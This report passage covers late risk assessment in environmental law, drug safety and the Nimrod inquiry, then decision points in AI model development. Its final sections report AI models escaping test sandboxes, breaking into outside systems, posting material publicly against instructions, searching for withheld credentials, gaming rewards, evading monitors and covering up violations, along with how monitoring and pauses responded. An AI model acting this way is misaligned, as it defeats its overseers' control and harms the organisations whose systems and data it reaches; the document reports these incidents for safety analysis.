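The Act mentions irreversible and irretrievable commitments only as one item in the list of things a statement must describe, but courts later turned the phrase into a deadline. *Conner v. Burford* (1988), the main Ninth Circuit example, required the government to assess the effects of oil and gas leases before selling them if the leases let companies build roads and drill without further approval. The government could wait until after the sale if it kept the power to forbid drilling. For the same reason, a tentative logging timetable is not an irreversible commitment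 if the agency can still change it.

The test in these cases is whether the government has given up its legal power to say no. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the same court also considered practical pressure. The Forest Service wanted to build a road to reach some timber and then assess the effects of selling it. It could still have refused the sales, but a finished road would have pushed it towards approving them, so the court required it to assess the road and the sales together before approving the road. Kleinfeld considered this a separate rule about connected projects, which had nothing to do with whaling.

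A test based on practical pressure is closer to how people lose options than one based on legal power, but it is harder to apply. A judge can assess legal power by reading the contract, whereas every contract and every month of work adds some practical pressure, and the courts have not set a threshold.

In 1977 the General Services Administration, which constructs federal buildings, argued that an environmental impact statement should be due only when resources are irreversibly committed. It could then finish the statement after congressional committees had approved its plans, and avoid spending money on projects that they might reject. GAO (1977), the audit office of Congress, replied that the Act sets an earlier deadline, because the committees were part of the review that a statement is supposed to accompany. It added that they had rejected only one of nine recent requests. The statements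 it sampled cost $125,000 each on average, so at that rejection rate waiting would save about $14,000 per project, on buildings that averaged about $56 million.

### Stopping the project, redoing the assessment or leaving the decision alone

If an agency assesses a project too late, a court can issue an injunction halting the work until the agency complies. Such injunctions were fairly uncommon in NEPA's early years. According to a survey that GAO cites, courts had completed 332 NEPA cases by mid-1975 and issued temporary injunctions in no more than 60. Some lasted a few weeks, and others lasted until the agency had written an adequate statement. Four injunctions were nominally permanent, but the agency could still proceed once it had complied.

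A court can also set aside the assessment and order a new one, as in the Makah case. A new assessment makes sense if the late one is likely to be biased, since people tend to defend what they have already decided. But the same agency does the new assessment, and it may still want the same answer.

A court can also leave the decision in force. In *Realty Income Trust v. Eckerd* (1977), an agency had sent Congress a building proposal without the required environmental impact statement and completed the statement later. The D.C. Circuit allowed construction to go ahead because no one was still claiming that the statement was inadequate, and writing another would have been pointless. The Makah majority distinguished its case because the whaling opponents did challenge the assessment's content.

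The Supreme Court's railway decision makes this last outcome more likely. As the law firm Hogan Lovells quotes it, a court may not have to cancel an approval over a flawed environmental impact statement unless there is reason to think a fuller one might have led the agency to refuse. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* adds that a court can send the analysis back to the agency while leaving the approval in effect.

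This resembles the value-of-information test, since missing analysis matters only if it could have changed the choice. But the more firmly an agency has committed itself to a project, the less likely it is to refuse it whatever the analysis finds, so applying the test to late assessments could benefit agencies that commit early. A court could avoid this by asking what the agency might have decided before it committed.

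### Assessment after consent in the European Union

European law sets a more definite deadline. Under the EU's directive on environmental impact assessment, authorities must assess a project before they consent to it if it is likely to have significant effects. The Court of Justice has still had to rule on what happens when they consent without an assessment.

In *Commission v Ireland* (2008), the Court considered an Irish system under which developers could build without permission and apply for it afterwards. It accepted that a country may legalise such a project after the fact, but only exceptionally and only if this doesn't let developers get round the rules. Irish law failed because it offered late permission even in ordinary cases. In *Comune di Corridonia* (2017), which concerned biogas plants already running in Italy, the Court added that a late assessment must cover the plant's effects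 since its completion as well as its future effects. Otherwise an operator could treat the damage already done as the starting point.

The Court has also allowed judges to keep an unlawful approval in force temporarily. Belgium had extended the life of two nuclear reactors at Doel without the necessary assessment. In *Inter-Environnement Wallonie* (2019), the Court said that a Belgian court could leave the extension in place only if ending it posed a genuine and serious threat to the electricity supply that Belgium couldn't avert in any other way, and only for as long as it took to correct the breach. European courts therefore consider whether suspending the project would do serious harm, while US courts, since the railway decision, consider whether a better statement might have changed the agency's mind. An agency in Europe thus gains less from showing that it would have gone ahead anyway.

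One of the projects in the Irish case was a wind farm at Derrybrien, where construction had set off a large peat landslide in 2003. Ireland still hadn't carried out a proper assessment by 2019, when the Court fined it €5 million plus €15,000 for each further day without one. When the planning board considered the project in 2022, it refused permission, and the owner decided to shut the wind farm down. A late assessment can therefore still reverse a decision if the authority is willing to refuse permission, but in this case the turbines had already been running for well over a decade.

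### Did the timing rules change decisions?

The GAO review is the most detailed early evidence. Auditors studied 29 impact statements that four agencies had completed in 1975 and the first half of 1976, for projects worth about $2.2 billion. The statements took 31 months on average, and the agencies completed all of them after they had finished planning the projects. This was often unavoidable because many of the projects were older than the Act. But in 11 cases, the agency made at least one major decision, such as approving the design or starting construction, before the statement was ready. In five other cases, the agency waited 10 to 18 months for the statement.

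Even these late statements had some effect. Officials told the auditors that the process had directly changed 10 of the 29 projects. Agencies moved dumping sites for dredged material, added gravel beds to help fish migrate, preserved an archaeological site and gave cyclists access to a road. Officials also said that NEPA had indirectly changed five projects, at least one of them among the 10, because earlier statements had made planners more aware of the environment. None of the changes the auditors listed cancelled a project, as one would expect if the agencies had already decided to build and were still working out the details.

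The auditors believed earlier statements would have brought greater benefits, but they couldn't show this from their sample, which contained no early statements for comparison. Their evidence on changes also came from officials who had some reason to present the process as useful. The agencies didn't always agree with the auditors about what counted as late. At Chief Joseph Dam in Washington state, the auditors found the Army Corps of Engineers had finished its statement on new power units a year and a half after construction began. The Corps put the gap at about a month, because it counted from its first construction contract and left out the equipment it had ordered earlier.

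The review came a year before the 1978 regulations, so it shows why the government wanted a firmer timing rule but not whether the rule worked. In a 1997 study of NEPA's first 25 years, the Council on Environmental Quality found that agencies often still started the process too late for it to be fully effective.

A court forced an earlier assessment of the breeder reactor programme, but it is hard to say how much difference this made. The government published the full statement at the end of 1975. Congress stopped funding the first demonstration plant, at Clinch River in Tennessee, in 1983, after years of argument about its cost and the spread of nuclear weapons. The statement may have helped the plant's opponents, but those two objections would probably have ended the funding without it.

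## What an assessment made after the decision can still change

When the Irish planning board refused permission for the Derrybrien wind farm, it reversed a decision that others had treated as settled for years. Reversal is the most direct effect a late assessment can have. The table lists five effects and what each depends on.

| What the late assessment changes | What has to be true | Example |
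|---|---|---|
| The decision itself | Someone can still stop the activity, and much of the harm lies ahead | Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib in 2004 |
| The conditions attached to it | A safeguard exists that reduces the harm and keeps most of the benefit | The multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab returned to the US market in 2006 with compulsory monitoring |
| The next decision | Similar decisions are coming, and the lesson carries over to them | US regulators asked for heart-safety trials of new diabetes drugs after a scare about rosiglitazone |
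| The method of assessment | The error came from the method, and people would otherwise use it again | Britain reorganised military air safety after losing a Nimrod aircraft in 2006 |
| Who answers for the decision | Records show who knew what, and an outsider examines them | The Nimrod inquiry criticised ten people for their part in the loss |

### Three drugs reassessed after approval

Late assessments are routine in medicine because the trials before approval are often too small or too short to detect rare or slow harms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. In a large trial published the next year, patients on rofecoxib had four to five times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck, the drug's maker, suggested that naproxen was protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't test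 this explanation. The FDA added the heart findings to the label in 2002, but the drug stayed on sale.

A better answer came from Merck's trial of whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. Among about 2,600 patients, heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients a year on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo. That is about one extra event for every 139 people who take the drug for a year. Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide on 30 September 2004. The withdrawal was easy in practice because patients could switch to other painkillers, but it couldn't help anyone the drug had harmed in the previous five years.

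Natalizumab shows how a late finding can lead to safeguards instead of a permanent withdrawal. The FDA approved it in November 2004. Within months, doctors learned that three trial patients had developed a rare brain infection, and two of them died. The manufacturers suspended sales in February 2005. Researchers then checked more than 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials, and estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over 18 months of treatment. At that rate, a trial that gives the drug to 1,000 people has a 37% chance of producing no cases. In June 2006 the FDA allowed sales to resume, but only for patients who joined a programme that checks them regularly for signs of infection.

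The rosiglitazone case had its clearest effect on other drugs. In 2007, eight years after rosiglitazone was approved, the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski combined 42 trials and estimated that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. The figure was uncertain and disputed for years. But in December 2008 the FDA asked the makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out an increase of more than 80% in heart attacks and similar events before approval, and of more than 30% in the longer run. One of the resulting trials found that a newer drug, empagliflozin, reduced deaths from heart disease and stroke.

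The release example from earlier in this report can show how much a late finding is worth to the next decision. Suppose a developer learns for certain whether its last model was dangerous, but too late to undo anything. Suppose also that there is a chance *s* that the next model shares the last one's condition, safe or dangerous, and that otherwise its chance of danger is the usual 4%. For the next release, the information is worth

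8.06*s* − 0.06

as long as this is above zero. If the next model is certain to be like the last one, this comes to 8, the same as perfect information before release. If there is only an even chance, it comes to about 4. A late assessment can therefore be worth a lot to someone who makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, but much less if each case differs from the last.

### Policies that nobody decides

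All three drugs had an approval date, so it is clear which decision the later findings came too late to inform. Many policies have no such date. The sociologist Carol Weiss drew this conclusion in *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980) from interviews in which she and two colleagues asked 155 senior officials in American federal, state and local mental health agencies whether they consciously used social science research in reaching decisions. Only 7% described a fairly concrete use. Another 50% gave general uses, such as keeping up with the field, and 10% said they used research but couldn't say how. The rest said they never used it (11%) or didn't use it consciously (22%).

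Some officials gave explanations like research arriving too late or not fitting the problem, but many objected to the question because they didn't think they made decisions. Federal officials thought Congress or the local agencies that ran the services made the real decisions. Local officials thought they were only following federal and state rules. In between, people wrote memos, edited drafts and answered queries, and over time these small steps ruled out alternatives without anyone feeling that they had chosen.

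Weiss gives the example of a federal agency that gets a call from a local programme with more applicants than places. A staff member gives off-the-cuff advice. Over the next few weeks, three more cities ring with similar questions, staff repeat the advice, and it becomes policy. A decision can also be a side effect of another decision. If a town adopts strict environmental rules to protect its coast and open spaces, it may keep out poorer families without ever discussing them.

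In Weiss's account, research influences such policies slowly, by becoming part of what officials know. They mix it with experience, conversation and news until they can no longer trace where an idea came from. A study that misses one decision may therefore still affect many small ones later, which is a good argument against judging an assessment only by whether it changed the decision it was written for.

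The evidence for this, though, is what officials said about themselves, and Weiss concedes that the effects may be impossible to measure, so the claim is hard to test. It also suits anyone whose report had no visible effect. Weiss was describing a whole body of research, and a single risk assessment may have much less influence. Small steps can also close off options as firmly as a formal decision. If nobody notices when that happens, nobody knows when an assessment is due, and it is more likely to come late.

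Some choices also remain large and distinct. Officials said they looked for research when starting something new or committing large sums, the kind of decisions one said "you lie awake nights on". Weiss's argument applies least to these choices, and people often commission risk assessments for them. About 15% of the officials also mentioned seeking research to support a case they were making, often to get money from a legislature.

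### Cost-benefit analysis after the choice

Carrigan and Shapiro (2017) write in *What's wrong with the back of the envelope* that American regulatory agencies often use cost-benefit analysis to justify decisions they have already made. Presidents of both parties have required agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major new rules since 1981. Supporters of the requirement want more efficient rules, while critics think it weakens protections for health and the environment, but Carrigan and Shapiro point out that both sides agree agencies often use the analysis this way.

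In a 2013 draft of the article, Carrigan and Shapiro explain how this happens. An agency has to publish a proposed rule for comment and then defend it, so it settles on a policy before publishing. The published analysis then serves mainly to defend that policy. The agency may compare it only with doing nothing and with an unreasonably strict rule, so that its own choice looks best. It may also hide debatable assumptions among details. The US workplace safety regulator once put the cost of a rule on chemical hazards at $2,102,747,140, which is more precise than any forecast of this kind can be. Agencies often publish identical analyses with the proposed and final rules, even after extensive public comment.

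The statistical evidence is more indirect. Shapiro and John Morrall compared over a hundred rules and found that better analyses were not associated with larger net benefits. Political factors, such as how much attention a rule attracted, did correlate with net benefits. This fits the idea that the analyses are political documents, but it doesn't show when the agencies made their decisions.

Carrigan and Shapiro recommend that agencies publish a rough "back-of-the-envelope" analysis well before they propose a rule. It would cover several realistic options, including some that differ only slightly, and ideally wouldn't reveal which one the agency preferred. The public could then comment while the choice was still open. Like the rough early test, such an analysis could be more useful than a perfect one that came too late.

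Carrigan and Shapiro argue that rough figures would usually be good enough to show whether a rule is worthwhile. In Shapiro and Morrall's data, fewer than 15% of rules had expected net benefits between zero and $100 million, while 27% were above $1 billion. However, these figures come from the analyses that Carrigan and Shapiro regard as advocacy, so the true margins may be narrower. Rough figures are also least reliable for comparing nearly identical options, where Carrigan and Shapiro expect the new analysis to be most useful.

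An earlier deadline may not help if the agency makes up its mind earlier too. It could choose in private, then publish long, impenetrable analyses of every option while claiming to be undecided. Carrigan and Shapiro expect it to do this whenever getting its preferred policy is worth the extra work. If most of the text can be copied from one option to the next, the reform could even make things worse. They therefore suggest subjecting agencies that publish opaque analyses to stricter review and letting agencies that comply skip the detailed analysis later.

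### The safety case for the Nimrod

A late assessment can also fail because everyone already believes they know the answer. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and ignited on a very hot pipe. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

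The Nimrod had a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. BAE Systems, the Ministry of Defence (MoD) and the defence company QinetiQ produced it over nearly four years, at a cost of more than £400,000, and finished in March 2005, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. In about 1969, 1979 and 1989, manufacturers had made the design decisions that made the fire possible, so the safety case came decades too late to change them. But it was finished a year and a half before the accident, when the air force could still have changed how it used the plane. After the crash, the MoD stopped refuelling Nimrods in the air.

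Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. But according to the executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the risk of fire from the hot pipe, and gave the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's team later rated that risk as tolerable. QinetiQ was supposed to be the independent adviser, but signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

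The inquiry attributed much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was evidence of safety, but it was weaker than it looked because much of it came from different conditions. The plane was getting older, the air force had been flying it much harder since the late 1990s, and the refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989. Fuel leaks on Nimrods in the 1970s and 1980s had also been warnings, as had a hot-air duct that burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress.

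In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that safety cases tended to be self-fulfilling because they set out to argue that a system was safe rather than look for reasons why it might not be. For systems already in service, he endorsed the advice of John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two specialists at the University of York, who thought it counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case that someone should have written during design. A late safety case should concentrate on the decisions that are still open by looking for hazards, checking whether the controls on them work, and showing where money and effort would reduce the risk most.

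The inquiry was itself a late assessment, completed three years after the crash, and it had more effect than the safety case. In response, the government set up a new safety regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), in April 2010. According to the MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), the government accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle. It refused to rename safety cases "risk cases", a change that Haddon-Cave hoped would remind people not to assume safety. The changes to the system for managing risk don't by themselves show that flying became safer.

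Haddon-Cave also criticised ten people, including two former heads of the military's logistics organisation. According to SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*, the inquiry judged people by what it was reasonable to expect of them at the time, given their rank and role. This guards against hindsight, since a hazard that looks obvious after a fire may not have been obvious before. But the threat of blame can still make people hide problems, so Haddon-Cave recommended a culture in which people report mistakes and are treated fairly when they do.

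### How people treat evidence about their own choices

The Nimrod team's complacency could be a failure particular to three organisations, or an example of something more general. Psychologists call the tendency to persist with a failing course of action escalation of commitment. Persisting can be rational, as the reactor example in the last section shows. It becomes a mistake, known as the sunk-cost effect, when people treat the money they have already spent as a reason in itself to continue.

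*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 samples from experiments that varied how much participants had already spent. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between two groups' average responses divided by the standard deviation. It was 0.50 overall and 0.44 in the 62 samples about whether to put more money into a project. If responses are normally distributed, a *d* of 0.44 means that the average person who has spent a lot is more inclined to continue than about 67% of people who have spent little.

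Results varied widely between experiments. In a computer treasure hunt, most players ignored how much they had paid to reach an island when deciding whether to keep digging. Roth and colleagues found no reliable sign that familiarity with economics protects people from the effect. For decisions about continuing a project, the effect was larger when a long time had passed since the first investment, although that estimate is imprecise. Most of the experiments used imaginary scenarios, and the evidence from actual behaviour is limited and inconsistent, according to *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*.

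A different problem may be that the late assessor made the original choice. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to act as a manager investing in one of a company's two product divisions. Some chose the division themselves, while others read that someone else had chosen it. They then learned how it had performed and divided a further $20 million between the two. Students put the most money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

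This result has not replicated well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment in Polish with 365 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as *d* = 0.26. They found no effect of personal responsibility, and participants put more money into whichever division was doing well. FORRT's replication database entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, also lists a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt with mixed results. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support.

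In the original study, Staw had the students who made the first choice write a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues left this step out of the Polish study because they thought it confused two effects, but the omission may matter. Nobody seems to have settled whether defending a choice is what ties people to it. If it is, we can infer little from the Polish result about officials and companies, who nearly always have to defend their decisions in writing.

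The evidence on how people judge what they have chosen is somewhat firmer. In a typical experiment, participants rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall. Part of this shift is an illusion, because the choice also reveals a preference that the first rating missed. Enisman and colleagues (2021) combined 43 studies designed to remove this problem and still found an effect of *d* = 0.40.

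Hart and colleagues (2009) combined studies in which participants could choose between information that supported their existing attitudes, beliefs or behaviour and information that challenged them. Participants preferred supporting information (*d* = 0.36), but the preference reversed when the challenging information was useful for their goals. This suggests that people will read a late assessment more fairly if they still have a related decision to make than if they only have a past one to defend.

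These effects are moderate and come mostly from experiments in which participants had little at stake. They make bias in a late assessment likely enough to guard against, but they don't show that every late assessment is a rationalisation.

### Conditions for a useful late assessment

Independence is the most obvious safeguard, because a favorable assessment from someone committed to the decision is weak evidence of safety. In the release example, 40 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. Suppose an assessor who is committed to the release never flags a safe model and flags only one dangerous model in five. If this assessor clears a model, the chance that it is dangerous falls only from 4% to 3.2%, compared with 0.9% after the rough test described earlier. But any model the assessor flags is certain to be dangerous. Unwelcome findings from a committed assessor therefore deserve to be taken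 seriously, which may be one reason why Merck's own trial ended the argument about rofecoxib so quickly.

QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod safety case shows that independence has to be real. Giving the later decision to someone new may also help. A study co-written by Dunegan tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support. But the new person may not be neutral. In experiments by Christopher Olivola, people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake if someone else had put time and money into baking it. A successor may likewise be more willing to continue a project because a predecessor invested in it.

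Someone must also be able to act on the result. Merck could withdraw its drug and the FDA could restrict one, but the officials in Weiss's study often believed that another office had the power to change things. An assessor should therefore find out at the start who could stop the activity or add a safeguard, and what each would cost. If nobody can do either, the assessment may still help with the next decision, and it should go to the people who will make it. Courts face the same question when they order a new impact statement, because repeating an assessment achieves little if the agency can no longer change its plans.

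Fixing the criteria in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. There was no agreed threshold for heart risk when the rosiglitazone analysis came out in 2007. The FDA restricted the drug in 2010 and lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, after a re-examination of one large trial. The makers of later diabetes drugs knew beforehand what increase in risk their trials had to rule out. The criteria also have to be specific. The Nimrod team was able to put a catastrophic risk in its category for tolerable ones.

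The criteria need to be set before the result is known, but they can be set after the original decision. A company that has already released an AI model, or an air force that has flown a plane for 30 years, can still write down what finding would make it stop, and then do the assessment.

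## The decisions in an AI model's development that close off options

A developer makes several decisions about an AI model before its public release, each with its own commitment point. But when people ask whether the developer tested the model in time, they usually mean in time for the release. The table lists the earlier decisions in their usual order.

| Decision | What it settles | What the developer can't undo | Evidence by then | What an assessment at that point would miss |
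|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | The run's size, data and security | Spending of money and computer time | Plans, results from smaller models | Abilities and habits that nobody predicted |
| Continuing the run | Whether to carry on, pause or go back to an earlier version | Anything the model has done outside its test environment | Tests of partly trained versions, records of their behaviour | Behaviour that appears only with more training or in real work |
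| Keeping the trained weights | Who can reach them and what protects them | Theft of a copy | Tests of the model and of the company's security | Earlier thefts, and weaknesses nobody tried to exploit |
| Internal deployment | Which staff can use the model, and what it can reach | Leaks, damage, and flawed work that others have built on | Short tests, trials by a small group | Rare failures in long tasks, misuse by staff |
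| Release through a service | Who outside can use it, with what safeguards | Harm already done, answers already given | Full tests, experience from internal use | Theft and internal harm before release, misuse that only outsiders think of |
| Publishing the weights | Whether anyone can run and alter the model | The publication itself | All of the above, plus any record as a hosted service | What people later turn the model into |

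In practice the steps overlap. Developers save versions of a model throughout training, so its weights could be stolen well before training ends, and staff may use an early version while work on later ones continues. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview no longer calls its section on risk assessment "Release decision process", partly because the assessment also informs decisions about whether to continue training.

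### Starting and continuing a training run

Before a training run starts, a developer has a plan but no model to test. Belfield (2025) points out in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that the developer already knows the expected dates, the amount of computation, the data, the security of the data centre, and who will test the model and for how long. It should also have some prediction of the model's abilities, since sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 to assess risks before and during training where appropriate. Governments could check these details against each other, because the computation and data should roughly fit the predicted abilities. Belfield accepts that training can still bring surprises.

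Changing course also costs the least at this point. Suppose that training the model in the earlier release example costs 3. If the developer can't test the model, it would expect to make 1.6 from the release and lose 1.4 overall, so it shouldn't start. Once it has spent the 3, though, releasing the model is still better than holding it back. As with the breeder reactor, a 4% chance of danger is enough to justify stopping the project before training but not afterward. If the developer knows it will have the rough test, the project is worth 7.04 − 3 = 4.04, so it should go ahead. Whether to start training can therefore depend on which tests will be possible later.

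During training, a developer can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in February 2026, during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic changed the tasks and resumed from a version without these habits. Because it noticed early, it had to discard only three days of training. It didn't detect a similar tendency to game rewards in an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training.

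A developer can also pause a run, but this brings expense and delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models that summer. The largest run it had planned was still on hold on 18 August, and the company said its new security standards had caused great cost and delay. OpenAI has also agreed in advance when to pause, much as aid agencies agree in advance when to act in an early action plan. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

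OpenAI soon had to stop training again. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that a research model gained limited internet access on 2 September and that the company resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days, which implies that it began more than two weeks after the incident.

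Pausing doesn't undo what a model has already done outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Experts cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that computing for OpenAI's investigation alone cost $4 million to $15 million. The news prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside partner's test environment had an internet connection that Anthropic didn't know about.

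The harm in these cases came from the evaluations, so a developer needs to assess the test environment before it can safely assess the model. Anthropic now asks outside testers to first have the model try to break out of the environment, under close supervision and with no internet connection.

### METR's case against relying on tests before release

In January 2025, METR argued that testing an AI model at release is too late to address the risks of theft, misuse by employees and harmful behaviour by the model inside the company. A carmaker can crash-test a car shortly before selling it because the main risk is to the people who will use it. METR thinks powerful AI is more like a dangerous pathogen or nuclear technology, where possession alone can endanger the public and society demands strong security long before deployment.

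METR also argues that training is much less reversible than deployment. Taking a model off a public service prevents outsiders from misusing it there, and stopping internal use ends the risks that come from that use. But after a developer stops training, the weights still exist, and without strong security a thief can still copy them.

Strictly speaking, METR's argument is about keeping the weights rather than training them, since a developer could prevent later theft by deleting them. But deletion would destroy what the developer had paid for, and it would not recover a copy that someone had already taken. Few companies are likely to delete a valuable model over a risk they hope to manage, so the argument mostly holds in practice.

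Security can lag behind a model, as it did at Anthropic. In early April 2026 the company made stronger defences its overriding priority, partly because it judged Mythos Preview capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. By then, staff had been using an early version of the model for more than a month, although Anthropic already had protections for its weights. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that held weights or customer data.

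The main reply to METR is that most misuse requires wide access. For example, a model that can help an amateur make a weapon does little harm before amateurs can use it. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, argues that misuse by people with few resources typically becomes a serious concern only after wide deployment, so developers can deal with it closer to release.

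This is a good argument for the timing of some tests, but it doesn't contradict METR. The Forum makes exceptions for models that can act autonomously, deceive their testers or help sophisticated attackers, because such models may be dangerous before deployment. METR accepts that pre-release testing is probably necessary. Both would test for theft and autonomous behaviour early. They differ mainly in how much risk they think models pose before release.

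The reply also depends on few people being able to use a model before release, or outside the public service. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback could use its models without the filters against biological weapons. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the filters and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers.

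Some models never reach a release test. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff were heavily using an unreleased model for coding and other work, and that the company had no plans to release it. A risk assessment required only before release would never be due for that model. Even when a release is planned, outside tests can come after internal use. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said its external safety tests finished after broad internal deployment.

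OpenAI's rules already partly match METR's position. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed development until it had the right safeguards. By then a possibly Critical model already existed. A rule about development therefore requires either a warning before a model reaches the threshold or a safety buffer below it.

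### What Anthropic checked before using Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a well-documented example of internal use before release. Anthropic gave staff an early version on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later. In *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues also say that it was available internally for at least six weeks before the announcement.

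With earlier models, Anthropic had allowed internal use as soon as tests during training suggested that a version was ready. Mythos Preview had improved so much that the company added a 24-hour review, mainly to check that the model wouldn't damage its own systems. During the review, only a small group could use the model, and it was not available in tools such as Claude Code, where it can run programs and change files. Staff from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. Among other things, they:

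- tested whether the model could evade safeguards or was hiding dangerous abilities
- repeated an automated audit of its behaviour while suppressing its awareness of being tested
- gave it a week's worth of real coding requests from staff and monitored what it did
- tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys

The model refused to help with the thefts, and the reviewers found no sign that it was consistently pursuing harmful goals. But they found that it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden tasks without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes invented steps in its work. Research leaders allowed wider use after looking at the findings.

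The review missed the most worrying behaviour. Over the following weeks, Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it stopped similar evaluations for every user. In another case it posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. It also searched computer memory for passwords and other credentials that staff had withheld. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't know how risky these versions were when it first deployed them.

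Part of the problem was that the worst behaviour was rare. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases of the model covering up a violation in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. Even at one in a million, testers who examined 100,000 transcripts would have only about a 10% chance of seeing a case. The automated auditor was also poor at imitating very long working sessions, and the short deadline led people to concentrate on blatant failures.

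More time would have helped with some of this, but not all. Anthropic could limit the danger by letting only a few people use the model, but they would give it a narrower range of work than the whole company would. Gradually expanding access, with monitoring at each stage, would probably reveal more than a longer test with the same small group. Anthropic still considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it, with trial runs on earlier versions and more tests inside the real tools.

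The published assessments came later. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Mythos Preview's system card and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which examines the risk that the model acts against the company's interests, are both dated 7 April. As with the Los Alamos report, these dates don't show when the analysis was done, and some of it must have been done earlier, but the public didn't see either document until six weeks after internal use began.

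### Stopping internal use

Internal deployment is easier to reverse than theft. In 2026 OpenAI let some staff use a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and saw behaviour its existing tests had missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than judging each action separately. When it replayed earlier situations with these safeguards, they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

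But one of the incidents had effects that OpenAI couldn't reverse. The model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After an hour, the model found a way out of its restricted environment and posted them there. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The leaked method did little harm, but OpenAI couldn't have recalled something dangerous either.

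The work a model does inside a company can also remain in use after the model is switched off. Anthropic uses Mythos Preview heavily to write code and generate data. Among the risks it considers are that a model could hide a backdoor in code or corrupt the training data of future models. Switching the model off would not undo either kind of damage. Anthropic rated the overall risk from such behaviour as very low, though higher than for its earlier models.

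### Hosted models and published weights

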